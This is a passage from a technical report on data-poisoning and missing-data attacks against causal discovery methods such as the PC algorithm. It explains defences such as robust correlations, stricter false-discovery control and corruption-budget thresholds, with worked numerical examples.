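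Suppose 10,000 patients have two yes-or-no traits. Both traits are present in 4,000 patients and both are absent in 4,000, while 1,000 patients have only the first trait and 1,000 have only the second. The false model makes the traits independent, with 2,500 patients in each of the four cells. The ratio of the false count to the true count is 2,500/4,000 = 0.625 for patients whose two values match and 2,500/1,000 = 2.5 for patients whose values differ, so the largest ratio, M, is 2.5. The attacker shows the analyst all 2,000 patients whose values differ and a random one in four of the other 8,000. The analyst sees about 1,000 patients in each cell, so the traits appear independent.

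The method works for any distribution in which M is finite. If a combination of values has true probability p and false probability q, the attacker shows each record with that combination with probability (q/p)/M. Visible records with that combination therefore make up p × (q/p)/M = q/M of the data. These shares are proportional to q, so the visible records follow the same distribution as draws from the false model. In total, they make up 1/M of the data.

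The attacker therefore has to hide more data to remove a stronger dependence. In the example, the correlation is 0.6 and the attacker has to hide both values for 60% of the patients. If the correlation were 0.1, with 2,750 patients in each matching cell and 2,250 in each of the others, M would be 1.11 and the attacker would still have to hide both values for 10% of the patients, or 1,000 people. Rejection sampling removes the dependence completely, so an attacker who only has to get the test statistic below its threshold could hide fewer values.

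Koyuncu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this attack makes the false model one of the best-fitting models for an analyst who chooses the model that makes the visible values most probable. The proof requires the analyst to assume that values are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on values that are still visible. PC doesn't choose graphs in this way, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But if the attacker hides all the affected values of a record together and PC tests only complete records, the targeted dependence is also absent from the data PC tests.

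With a limited dataset, rejection sampling gives the attacker little control over how much to hide. The team therefore also trained a neural network that takes a record's values and outputs the probability of hiding each possible combination of them. Training repeatedly simulated an analyst fitting a model to the partly hidden data and adjusted the network until the fit approached the false model. A penalty kept the number of hidden values down.

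### Three experiments on hidden data

Each of the team's experiments tried to remove one edge from the learned graph. The team compared its attacks with random hiding, which hid the same amount of data in the same columns regardless of the values. Two of the analyst's methods were versions of PC that used Fisher's test at the 1% level. One was MissPC, which is designed for incomplete data. The other filled each gap with the average of its column and then ran ordinary PC. The table gives the share of runs in which the targeted edge was missing.

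| Data | Share of all entries hidden | Method | Attack | Random hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 simulated variables, 1,000 records | 27% | MissPC | 100% | 0% |
| | | Averages, then PC | 100% | 0% |
| 6 simulated variables, 50,000 records | about 23% | MissPC | 5% | 0% |
| | | Averages, then PC | 0% | 0% |
| 11 proteins and lipids, 853 records | 14% | MissPC | 100% | 100% |
| | | Averages, then PC | 100% | 65% |

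The three-variable experiment is the clearest success against PC. One variable caused the other two, and the attacker wanted to remove one of the two edges. The neural network hid 40% of the entries in two of the columns. In all 50 runs, the attack removed the targeted edge and left the rest of the skeleton unchanged. Random hiding never removed that edge, so the result depended on which values were hidden, not just how many.

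Koyuncu and colleagues used rejection sampling only for the six-variable graph, where it nearly always failed against PC. The attack tried to lower the strength of the targeted edge from 0.4 to 0.25 rather than to zero. They chose this target because NOTEARS, a different causal discovery algorithm, fits all the edges together and then drops those weaker than 0.3. This change already hid both targeted columns in 70% of the records, and lowering the strength further would have hidden too much data.

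PC can easily detect an effect of strength 0.25. The attack left both variables visible in about 15,000 of the 50,000 records. If nothing else acts on the pair and both noise terms have variance 1, an effect of 0.25 gives a correlation of about 0.24 and a Fisher statistic of about 30, well above the 1% threshold of 2.58. Koyuncu and colleagues likewise suggested that PC may have kept the edge because its threshold is lower than that of NOTEARS. The attack's failure against PC therefore shows that an attack tuned to one algorithm's cut-off need not work on another. It is weak evidence that PC resists hidden data, because the attack was not designed to make the two variables test as independent.

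The same experiment shows why the attack needs to be compared with random hiding. MissDAG, which extends NOTEARS to incomplete data, starts from a guess about how the variables vary together. The attack removed the edge in every run with all five guesses tested. Random hiding also removed it in every run with one of those guesses, and in 40% to 85% of runs with three others. Random hiding always left the edge in place only when MissDAG started from the correct answer.

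The third experiment used the Sachs dataset, a common test for causal discovery that contains measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells. Its accepted graph has 17 edges, which algorithms have trouble recovering even from complete data. The team therefore used the graph that NOTEARS learned from the complete data as its reference, which differed from the accepted graph by 12 edges. It then chose a correct edge, from the protein plc to the lipid pip2, and trained a neural network to hide about half of the values of plc, pip2 and the related lipid pip3.

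For MissPC this result shows very little, since random hiding also removed the edge in all 20 runs. Koyuncu and colleagues suggest that PC doesn't recover the reference graph even from complete data, in which case there may have been no edge to remove. Hiding half the values also leaves fewer records for each test, so the tests miss weak dependences and PC deletes weak edges no matter how the attacker chooses the values. When the analyst filled the gaps with averages, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs and random hiding in 13. But in both cases the learned graph differed from the reference by nine or more edges on average, so an analyst already had little reason to trust it.

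The result was clearer for NOTEARS on the same data. With missing values replaced by averages, the attack removed the edge in every run, compared with 45% for random hiding, and the resulting graph was closer to the reference. These experiments show that hiding true values can defeat PC in a graph of three variables, but not how well it works in larger graphs.

### Hiding values from a regression

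In 2026 Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues extended their attack to analysts who fit an ordinary regression. *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* considers three common ways of handling missing data: dropping incomplete records, filling the gaps with column averages, and predicting the missing values from the other columns by regression. None of the experiments used PC, but some attacked a test closely related to the ones PC runs.

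The attack has two nested problems. The inner one approximates the model the analyst would fit if the attacker hid values with given probabilities, accounting for how the analyst handles missing values. The outer one adjusts those probabilities to bring the fitted model closer to the attacker's goal, with a penalty for each hidden value. This avoids searching all 2^(N × d) possible sets of hidden values in a table with N records and d columns.

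In one small example, the analyst used logistic regression to predict which of two classes a point belonged to from its coordinates, x and y. The attacker hid x for 8.4% of the points, and the analyst filled the gaps with the average. The p-value of the coefficient of x became 0.688, so the analyst would conclude that x adds nothing once y is known. The model's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, which would hardly look suspicious.

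This is in effect a conditional independence result, because if the regression model is correct, the coefficient of x is zero exactly when the class is independent of x given y. Regression-based tests in causal discovery check for the same condition, and a PC algorithm that used one would delete the edge between x and the class after this single result. The hidden values would also affect the other tests on x, but the experiment did not measure the effect on the rest of the graph.

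The team then tried the attack on four real datasets, covering wine quality, credit risk, Californian house prices and diabetes. In each one the attacker chose a highly significant predictor and hid only its values. The attacks hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of these values, except for one on the housing data that assumed the analyst would drop incomplete records and hid 40.2%. Whenever the attacker correctly anticipated how the analyst would treat the missing values, the predictor became insignificant at the 5% level. Hiding the same amount at random never did this.

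Attacks sometimes worked even when the attacker guessed the analyst's method wrong. Those designed for analysts who drop incomplete records generally also worked when the analyst filled in missing values with averages, but those designed for averages often failed when the analyst dropped records. MICE, which repeatedly predicts the missing values in each column from the other columns, resisted the attacks best. It kept the predictor significant in the housing and wine data, but attacks designed for dropped records succeeded against it in the credit and diabetes data.

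Another experiment targeted the size of a causal effect, using a dataset of 11,400 pairs of twins who each weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The treatment was being the heavier twin and the outcome was death in infancy. Mortality was 17.69% among the lighter twins and 16.08% among the heavier ones, so the true average effect was −1.61 percentage points. To imitate an observational study, the team kept one twin from each pair at random. The attacker aimed to shift the estimated effect to +10 points, which would make being heavier look much more dangerous.

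The attacker couldn't change or hide the treatment and hid only values of two background variables, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain. The team planned the attack against a simple logistic regression, then tested it on four other estimators: two neural networks (TARNet and T-Net), a linear model, and a causal forest, which averages many decision trees. The team also limited the share of records the attacker controlled. The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, when the analyst filled the gaps with averages.

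| Records the attacker controls | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of values hidden in the two columns | 7.2% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| TARNet | 10.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| T-Net | 10.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
| Linear model | 9.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal forest | 7.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

An attacker who controlled the whole dataset reached or nearly reached the target for three of the four estimators by hiding only 7.2% of the values in the two columns. Hiding the same amounts at random gave estimates between −4.7 and 0.04, most of them close to the true effect. The attack also worked when analysts filled in the missing values with MICE, although the attacker had planned for them to use averages.

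With these estimators, the analyst chooses the treatment, outcome and adjustment variables in advance instead of learning a graph, so the attack distorts the estimated effect but not the causal direction, which is assumed. The results for partial control are still informative about datasets that combine records from several suppliers. An attacker who supplied half the records pushed all four estimates to at least +3 points. With a quarter of the records, three of the estimates still had the wrong sign, while T-Net's stayed at −1.5, close to the true effect.

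## Dependence measures that limit the pull of single records

The ordinary correlation does not limit the influence of a single planted record. An analyst can replace it with a measure that does and leave the rest of the PC algorithm unchanged. Researchers have built two such versions of PC, one using a robust estimate of spread and the other using ranks. Both prevent an attacker from reversing a test's result with a single extreme record, but a few dozen unremarkable records can still do so.

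### A correlation built from distances

With Fisher's test, PC uses the data only to compute the correlation between each pair of variables, then calculates all partial correlations from these. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Robustification of the PC-algorithm for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, therefore used a robust estimate of each pairwise correlation and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

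They start by writing the correlation ρ in terms of spreads. Let u and v be X and Y, each divided by its standard deviation. The variance of u + v is 2 + 2ρ and the variance of u − v is 2 − 2ρ, so

ρ = [var(u + v) − var(u − v)] / [var(u + v) + var(u − v)]

Kalisch and Bühlmann then replace every standard deviation in this calculation with Qn, an estimator of spread that Rousseeuw and Croux published in 1993. Qn is 2.2219 times the k-th smallest distance between pairs of the n values. Here k = h(h − 1)/2 and h = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, so k is roughly a quarter of the number of pairs. The factor 2.2219 makes Qn agree with the standard deviation in large Gaussian samples.

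For the values 1, 2, 4, 7 and 100, h and k are both 3. The three smallest pairwise distances are 1, 2 and 3, so Qn is 2.2219 × 3, or about 6.7. Qn stays the same if the last value is 10 or a million instead of 100. The standard deviation rises from 3.7 to 43 when the last value changes from 10 to 100.

The choice of k also determines how much corruption Qn can tolerate. Any h uncorrupted values form k pairs, so as long as h values are uncorrupted, the k-th smallest distance can't exceed the largest distance between two of them, whatever the other values are. An adversary must therefore corrupt about half of the records to make Qn arbitrarily large. Statisticians call this share the breakdown point, and Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that their version of PC also has a breakdown point of 50%. The ordinary correlation has a breakdown point of zero in large samples, because one sufficiently extreme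 record can push it close to 1 or −1.

On clean Gaussian data, Qn is 82% as efficient as the standard deviation, so it needs 100 records to match the precision that the standard deviation reaches with 82. The robust version of PC still uses Fisher's threshold, which assumes the precision of the ordinary correlation. As a result, a test at a nominal 5% level falsely rejects independence about 7.5% of the time for two independent Gaussian variables in a large sample.

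Estimating each correlation separately can also produce a set of correlations that no dataset could have. If the estimates are 0.9 for X and Y, 0.9 for Y and Z, and 0.6 for X and Z, the partial correlation of X and Z given Y comes out as −1.1. In *High Dimensional Sparse Covariance Estimation via Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Rütimann and Bühlmann (2009) ran PC on a different robust estimate, the orthogonalized Gnanadesikan-Kettenring estimator, which adjusts all the entries together so that they form a valid covariance matrix.

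### Robust PC in simulations

Kalisch and Bühlmann compared the standard and robust versions on random graphs of 10, 25 and 50 variables, with 100 to 10,000 records and eight significance levels between 0.0001 and 0.3. In one set of simulations, all the noise was Gaussian. In a second, a tenth of the noise came from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces moderate outliers. In a third, a tenth came from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. They scored each result by its structural Hamming distance, roughly the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the correct graph.

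| Noise | Version with fewer errors |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Standard |
| 10% from the t distribution | Standard |
| 10% from the Cauchy distribution, α up to 0.03 | Robust |
| 10% from the Cauchy distribution, α above 0.03 | Standard |

The standard version had a small but statistically clear lead on clean and mildly contaminated data. Under Cauchy noise, it did best at α = 0.1, while the robust version did equally well at every level up to 0.03 and worse at higher levels.

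In a further experiment with 50 variables and only 100 records, Kalisch and Bühlmann added Cauchy noise to the data. The standard version then found a much smaller share of the true edges and added more false ones. The robust version hardly changed on either count, and its main advantage was that it kept finding true edges.

Rütimann and Bühlmann saw the same pattern with 80 variables and 50 records, although they measured the accuracy of the estimated covariance matrix instead of the graph. The robust and standard versions were about equally accurate with Gaussian or t-distributed noise, and the robust version was more accurate with Cauchy noise.

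These outliers differ from planted records because each extreme value entered through the noise of one variable and then passed along the arrows to that variable's effects. In the chain X → Y → Z, a huge noise value in X moves Y and Z in the proportions set by the causal effects, so X and Z are still independent given Y. A planted record with X = 3, Y = 0 and Z = 3 breaks those proportions. The simulations show that robust PC copes with outliers from the true causal process, but they did not test it on records that contradict that process.

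Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that robust PC finds the right equivalence class in large samples, but their theorem assumes Gaussian data without contamination, so it doesn't cover planted records.

Robust PC also took about 25 times as long. On the computer they used in 2008, the standard version took about 10 minutes on a graph of 1,000 variables, and the robust one took about 3 hours. They therefore offer a check for whether to use the robust version. For each variable, the analyst divides the standard deviation by Qn, averages these ratios over all variables, and compares the average with its values in simulated data that have no outliers or only moderate ones. With Gaussian data as the reference, the check flagged 97% of contaminated datasets and 5% of clean ones.

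It would seldom detect the attacks in this report. Planting 23 records at (3, 3) among 10,000 raises the ratio by about 0.4% for each of the two attacked variables. With ten variables, the average rises by less than 0.1%, slightly less than it typically varies by chance.

### Ranks instead of values

Harris and Drton (2012), in *PC Algorithm for Gaussian Copula Graphical Models*, replaced the ordinary correlation with one of two older measures that use only the order of the values. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties it equals

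1 − 6 Σ (rank of X − rank of Y)² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's τ is the share of record pairs in which the record with the larger X also has the larger Y, minus the share in which it has the smaller Y.

For Gaussian data, the analyst can convert Spearman's correlation s to the ordinary correlation with the formula 2 sin(πs/6), and Kendall's τ with sin(πτ/2). PC then computes partial correlations from the converted values as usual.

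This method assumes that the data follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that each variable is a strictly increasing function of a hidden variable and the hidden variables are jointly Gaussian. Incomes, for example, may be far from Gaussian while their logarithms are close to it. Strictly increasing functions preserve order, so the observed values have the same ranks as the hidden ones, and the analyst doesn't need to know the functions.

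Harris and Drton compared the rank version with the ordinary and Qn versions in simulations on graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with 32 to 3,162 records. For each method and setting, they kept the significance level that gave the most accurate graphs, which an analyst can't do without knowing the true graph.

- On Gaussian data, the rank version was only marginally worse than the ordinary one. The Qn version lagged somewhat in small samples.
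- When they transformed each variable to have a very heavy-tailed distribution, the rank version was far better. The other two did about as badly as a method that always returns a graph without edges.
- When a fifth of the noise came from a Cauchy distribution, the rank version beat the Qn version, which in turn beat the ordinary one on the larger graphs.

The theory does not cover the third result, because the contaminated data do not follow a Gaussian copula. As in the earlier simulations, the outliers entered through the noise and were consistent with the true graph. Rank correlations take hardly any longer to compute than ordinary ones, and Harris and Drton see almost no disadvantage in making them the standard choice for continuous data.

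Their main theorem bounds the probability that PC returns the wrong equivalence class:

(A/2) · p² · exp[−B λ⁴ n c² / (36 q²)]

Here p is the number of variables, q is the largest number of neighbours of any variable plus 2, and A and B are constants. The number c is the smallest nonzero partial correlation relevant to PC. The number λ is the smallest eigenvalue among the correlation matrices of q variables, and it is close to zero when some variables nearly determine another. The bound falls quickly as n grows, but it is much weaker when c or λ is small.

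One step of the proof holds whatever the source of the error. If every estimated correlation lies within

ε = cλ² / [(4 + c)q + λcq]

of the true value, then every partial correlation is accurate to within c/2, and a cut-off at c/2 gives the right answer in every test. Suppose c is 0.1, λ is 0.5 and no variable has more than two neighbours. The tolerance ε is then 0.0015. Five planted records among 10,000 can shift a converted rank correlation by about that much, and ordinary sampling error is already several times larger. PC can still succeed outside this tolerance, since the proof allows for the worst case, but the guarantee leaves almost no room for an adversary.

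### Why a 50% breakdown point does not protect a test

The breakdown point measures how many bad records it takes to drive an estimate to an extreme, but an attacker who wants a false edge only has to move the correlation past the detection limit, about 0.02 for 10,000 records.

Suppose X and Y are independent and an adversary plants 10% of the records, half with very high values on both variables and half with very low ones. This is far below the 50% that would break Qn, and the resulting correlation is only about 0.29 with Qn and 0.28 with ranks. Fisher's statistic would still be about 3 with 100 records and about 30 with 10,000, so the test would reject independence in both cases.

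The cap on each record's influence determines how many planted records are needed to barely reject independence. With Spearman's correlation, a record that ranks highest on both variables adds about 3/n, whether its values are 3 or 300 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the correlation from 0 to the detection limit with 10,000 records therefore takes 66 planted records. The conversion that Harris and Drton use multiplies small correlations by about π/3, which reduces the number to about 64. A planted record at (c, c) shifts the Qn correlation by at most about 2.9/n, so reaching the limit with that measure takes about 69.

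| Honest records | Ordinary correlation, records at (3, 3) | Converted rank correlation | Qn correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | about 20 | about 22 |
| 10,000 | 23 | about 64 | about 69 |
| 1,000,000 | 219 | about 620 | about 680 |

These calculations assume Gaussian variables whose sample correlation starts at zero, and Fisher's test at the 5% level. With 10,000 records, the robust measures increase the number of records an attacker needs from 1, planted at (15, 15), to between 60 and 70. If the attacker already keeps every value within three standard deviations to avoid notice, the number increases about threefold. In both cases the attacker still needs less than 1% of the data.

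Robust measures also give the attacker less reason to use conspicuous values. Moving the planted records from three standard deviations to two raises the number needed from 23 to 50 with the ordinary correlation, but only from about 64 to about 70 with converted ranks.

Hiding a dependence also takes about three times as many planted records when the test uses ranks. With 10,000 honest records and a correlation of 0.1, an attacker needs about 250, compared with 88 for the ordinary correlation. In the chain where 77 records reversed the arrow Y → Z by hiding the weak dependence of X and Z, an attacker would need about 220 against the rank version of PC.

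Conditioning removes part of this protection. In the earlier example, where S explained 75% of the variance of both X and Y, six records were enough to create a false dependence given S. With converted rank correlations, it takes about 17 records, compared with 64 without conditioning. Each record can move each pairwise correlation only by a limited amount, but the partial correlation formula divides by the small share of variance that S leaves unexplained, which magnifies the errors.

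As with the ordinary correlation, more data don't help against an adversary who controls a fixed share of the records. With one planted record for every 400 honest ones, the converted rank correlation of two independent variables is about 0.008 at every sample size. A test with 10,000 records usually misses a correlation this small. Above about 63,000 records, the detection limit falls below 0.008 and the test usually reports a false dependence. With a million records, Fisher's statistic is about 8. With the ordinary correlation, the test usually reports a false dependence above about 8,000 records, so robust measures let an analyst use about eight times as much data before such an attack usually succeeds.

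The same thing happens in kernel tests, which can also limit the influence of each record. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two records always lies between 0 and 1, however extreme their values are. Suppose X and Y are independent standard normal variables and the kernel has a width of one standard deviation. Planted records at a single far-off point, making up a small share ε of the n records, add about 2.5nε² to the test statistic. Without an attack, the statistic averages about 0.18, and the threshold at the 5% level is about 0.38. With 10,000 records, about 30 planted ones are enough to raise the average to the threshold. A bounded kernel prevents a single record from deciding the test, but the number of planted records needed still grows only with √n.

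The robust measures don't help with yes-or-no variables. All the "no" records tie for one rank and all the "yes" records for another, so Spearman's correlation equals the ordinary one. If two independent traits each occur in 1% of 10,000 records, adding three records with both traits still creates a false dependence. Qn fails because at least about half of all pairs of records have the same value, which makes the k-th smallest distance zero, and computing the correlation then means dividing by zero.

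The cap puts a known limit on how much one record can affect a test on continuous data, and an analyst can use that limit to set a higher threshold.

### Outliers that nobody planted

Outliers are another reason, besides planted records, to want a robust measure. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 causal discovery methods on 1,000 simulated causal systems with 10 to 100 variables. They created outliers in some of the datasets by adding large, heavy-tailed jumps to about 2.5% of the entries. For PC, they ran PC-stable with Fisher's test at the 5% level on 1,000 records per dataset.

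They scored each graph by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows the method found. Where PC left an edge undirected, they chose a direction at random before scoring.

| Method | F1 without added difficulties | F1 with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GIES, which searches for the best-scoring graph | 0.51 | 0.36 |
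| LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| FoundCause, a pretrained neural network | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Regression in a random variable order, as a control | 0.28 | 0.26 |

With outliers, PC scored below the control, which puts the variables in a random order. No other problem in the benchmark hurt PC as much. Its F1 was 0.30 or higher with missing values, weak effects, extra noise, or entries shuffled within their columns. But some datasets with outliers also had a second problem, so the outliers may not account for the whole drop in F1 from 0.33 to 0.23.

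The benchmark also included outliers like those Kalisch and Bühlmann simulated, which enter through a variable's noise, so the data still follow the true graph. On a separate score for individual edges, PC reached 0.22 on edges into variables with such noise and 0.24 on edges into variables with Gaussian noise. This small difference fits the idea that outliers do less damage when they arise within the causal process than when they come from changes to the finished records, although the two kinds of outlier also differed in size and frequency.

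Measures that treat each pair of variables separately are better suited to scattered errors of this sort. If the altered entries fall at random, about 5% of the records have an error in at least one of two given variables, but in a dataset with 50 variables about 72% of the records contain an error somewhere. A robust method that needs most complete records to be clean would fail on such data, but Qn and rank correlations would still have about 95% clean records for each pair. Li and colleagues did not run either robust version of PC, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy they would recover.

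## Thresholds that allow for corrupted records

If each record has only a limited influence on the test statistic, an analyst can calculate how far a given number of forged records could shift it and raise the threshold by more than that amount. A higher threshold makes it harder for an attacker to create a false dependence, but easier to hide a real one.

### A stricter significance level

The simplest way to raise the threshold is to lower α. The table shows how many planted records each attack needs at four significance levels, using Fisher's test with 10,000 uncorrupted records and planted records three standard deviations from the mean.

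| α | Detection limit | Records to create a false dependence | Records to hide a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.020 | 23 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.026 | 30 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 0.033 | 38 | 73 |
| 0.0001% | 0.049 | 57 | 55 |

In every row, the two attacks together need about 111 planted records. Each record moves the correlation by about the same amount in either direction, and together the attacks cover the whole range from 0 to 0.1. Changing α only moves the threshold within that range.

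The last row puts the threshold about halfway between zero and 0.1, as Kalisch and Bühlmann's formula does when the smallest real correlation is 0.1. The two attacks then require about the same amount of corruption, but the analyst misses more of the weaker dependences even if nobody tampers with the data. A test at the 5% level almost always detects a true correlation of 0.05, but this threshold misses it 46% of the time.

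### Controlling the share of false edges

PC runs many tests at the same α, so the share of false edges in its graph can be far higher than α. Li and Wang (2009) give an example in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the Association/Causality Structure* with 100 genes and 150 true connections among 4,950 pairs. If 5% of the 4,800 unconnected pairs get an edge and 90% of the true connections are kept, the graph has 240 false edges and 135 true ones, so 64% of its edges are false.

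The expected share of false edges among all reported edges is the false discovery rate. To keep it below a chosen level q, Li and Wang changed how PC decides on deletions:

1. For each pair of variables, store the largest p-value from any test so far.
2. Sort the stored p-values of all H pairs from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest position i at which the p-value is at most q · i / H.
4. Keep the edges up to that position and delete the rest, then repeat whenever a stored p-value rises.

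The simulations used 48 networks of 15 to 30 binary variables, with 50 datasets of 500 records drawn from each. With α at 5%, ordinary PC's false discovery rate ranged from about 5% to 35%. With q at 5%, the new method's rate stayed below 5% on every network, but the method generally found fewer of the true edges.

Strobl and colleagues extended the approach to arrowheads. When a claim behind an arrow requires several test results at once, they bound its p-value by the sum of the individual tests' p-values. They also divide the cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/H, which keeps the guarantee valid however the p-values depend on one another.

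Both guarantees assume uncorrupted records. Li and Wang's proof requires tests that detect every real dependence in a large enough sample, and they note that standard tests do so if the records are independent draws from one distribution. Strobl and colleagues also assume that the result of each test depends only on whether that independence holds. Planted records violate both conditions, because they come from a different source and can change the results of several tests together. In the chain X → Y → Z, for example, the 77 records that reversed the arrow Y → Z left three dependences in support of the false collider. The weakest had a test statistic of 7.1, and the sum of the three p-values is about 10⁻¹².

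The correction still makes a false dependence somewhat harder to create, because it acts as a stricter α. In the gene example, if 135 edges pass, the cut-off is 0.05 × 135 / 4,950, or about 0.0014. With 10,000 records, an attacker then needs 37 planted records instead of 23 to create a false dependence. Strobl and colleagues' more cautious divisor raises this to 44, but lowers the number needed to hide a correlation of 0.1 from 88 to 67.

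This cut-off also gives attackers a new way to interfere, because it depends on all the pairs at once. Every forged edge with a tiny p-value raises i and loosens the cut-off for all the others. Conversely, Li and Wang point out that a new p-value for one pair can remove edges elsewhere. An attacker who hides a few strong dependences could therefore also delete weaker edges whose own tests did not change.

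### A threshold with a corruption budget

Schrab and Kim (2025), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, derive a threshold from the number of records an adversary may have changed. They start from the ordinary permutation test. The analyst computes the statistic T₀ on the real data, then shuffles the Y values among the records B times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle, giving T₁ to T_B. The test rejects independence if T₀ exceeds q, the (1 − α) quantile of all B + 1 values. If no records are corrupted, it falsely rejects with probability at most α.

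The robust version also needs the corruption budget r, which the analyst has to choose, and the sensitivity Δ. The sensitivity is the most that the statistic can change when one record is replaced, in any dataset and under any shuffle. The test then rejects independence only if

T₀ > q + 2rΔ

The proof compares the corrupted data with the uncorrupted data, which the analyst never sees. Let U₀, U₁, …, U_B be the statistics on the uncorrupted data under the same shuffles, and let q̃ be their (1 − α) quantile.

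1. Replacing r records moves every statistic by at most rΔ, so T₀ is at most U₀ + rΔ.
2. The quantile also moves by at most rΔ, so q is at least q̃ − rΔ.
3. If the robust test rejects, then U₀ + rΔ ≥ T₀ > q + 2rΔ ≥ q̃ + rΔ, and therefore U₀ > q̃.
4. The ordinary test would then have rejected on the honest data too, which happens with probability at most α if X and Y are independent.

The argument holds for every sample size, however the adversary chooses which records to change, and even if the adversary changes fewer than r. The same r bad records enter every test that PC runs, so the analyst doesn't have to increase r with the number of tests.

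The rule works only if Δ is small, so the analyst can't use the ordinary correlation and needs a statistic that limits how much each record can change it, such as a rank correlation.

### What the budget costs in an example

The average sign product is a simple statistic of this kind. It uses a reference value for each variable, chosen in advance, such as the variable's known median. A record scores +1 if X and Y lie on the same side of their reference values and −1 if they lie on opposite sides, and the statistic is the absolute value of the average score. Replacing one record changes one X and one Y. After a shuffle these usually belong to two different pairs, so two scores can flip. Each flip changes the average by 2/n, so Δ = 4/n.

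With 10,000 records and independent variables, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.01, and q at the 5% level is about 0.020. Allowing for 25 corrupted records adds 2 × 25 × 4 / 10,000 = 0.02, which raises the threshold to about 0.040. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the expected score is (2/π) arcsin ρ, or 0.032 for ρ = 0.05 and 0.064 for ρ = 0.1. The table gives the chance of detecting these correlations when no records are corrupted.

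| Budget r | Threshold | Chance of detecting 0.05 | Chance of detecting 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 22% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.3% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.100 | nearly 0% | less than 0.1% |

If the test allows for 1% of the records to be corrupted, a correlation would have to be about 0.17 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An analyst who suspects one hospital in twenty of supplying corrupted records would have to set r to 500, which would put the threshold at about 0.42. Two variables with uncorrupted records would usually reach that threshold only if their correlation were above 0.61.

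Much of this loss arises because the rule is general and must hold for every statistic and the worst possible shift in both T₀ and q. Here, replacing 25 records changes at most 25 scores in the unshuffled data, which moves T₀ by at most 0.005. It hardly moves q, which depends on how many values lie on each side of the reference. A threshold of about 0.025 would therefore be enough, and the test would detect a correlation of 0.05 about 77% of the time instead of 22%. Under the worst attack within the budget, the general threshold of 0.040 gives false rejections about 0.05% of the time, far below the 5% the analyst allowed, whereas the ordinary threshold of 0.020 would give them about 14% of the time.

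Schrab and Kim acknowledge that their tests can be conservative and suggest refining them for milder attacks. For PC, fitting the threshold to the chosen statistic seems worth the effort.

### The kernel version

Sign products detect only dependences that make X and Y rise or fall together. Schrab and Kim's main independence test instead uses HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion), which for suitable kernels, including the Gaussian one, is zero only if the variables are independent. It is the square root of T/n, where T is the kernel statistic described earlier, computed without a conditioning variable. If the two kernels never exceed K and L, the sensitivity is at most

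Δ = 4√(KL) · (n − 1) / n²

For Gaussian kernels K and L are 1, so Δ is again about 4/n.

With 10,000 records of two standard normal variables and kernels one standard deviation wide, the ordinary threshold for HSIC is about 0.006, and a budget of 25 corrupted records raises it to 0.026. A Gaussian pair needs a correlation of roughly 0.02 for an even chance of exceeding the first threshold and roughly 0.13 for the second. In return, an attacker who plants records at one distant point needs about 160 instead of about 30.

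Schrab and Kim also prove how small a dependence the test can reliably detect. It has power of at least 1 − β whenever the true HSIC is at least a constant times

max{ √(max{log(e/α), log(e/β)} / n), r/n }

and no valid test can improve on this except in the constant. The first term is the usual limit from sampling error, and the second comes from the corrupted records. As long as r is at most of order √n, the first term dominates and the rate is the same as without corruption.

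In this sense Schrab and Kim describe robustness as free at low corruption, but that description ignores constants. A budget of 25 among 10,000 records is well below √n = 100, yet it raised the smallest detectable correlation about sixfold in the kernel example. The effect is smaller in larger samples. If r stays at 25 while n grows to a million, the budget adds only 0.0002 to the threshold.

If the adversary controls a fixed share of the records, r/n stays constant as the sample grows. With a share of 0.25%, the budget adds 0.02 to the threshold at every sample size. In an ordinary test, extra honest records lower the threshold beneath the adversary's contribution and so produce a false dependence. The budget prevents this, but it also keeps weak dependences undetectable however much data the analyst collects.

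The proof that r/n is unavoidable uses two yes-or-no variables, each split evenly. If their correlation is 0.0025, a dependent sample of 10,000 records differs from some independent sample by only 12.5 records on average. An adversary who can change up to 25 records can usually turn one into the other, so no test that is valid against this adversary can reliably detect the dependence.

### Robust tests from private ones

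Another robust test comes from research on privacy. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (Kim and Schrab, 2026) develops a version of the HSIC test that satisfies differential privacy, meaning that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. To satisfy this guarantee, the test adds random noise, in proportion to Δ/ε, to T₀ and to every shuffled statistic.

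Replacing r records changes the private test's probability of rejection by at most a factor of e^(rε). If the analyst runs the test at level αe^(−rε), so that it falsely rejects with at most that probability on honest data, its false rejection probability is therefore at most α when r records are corrupted.

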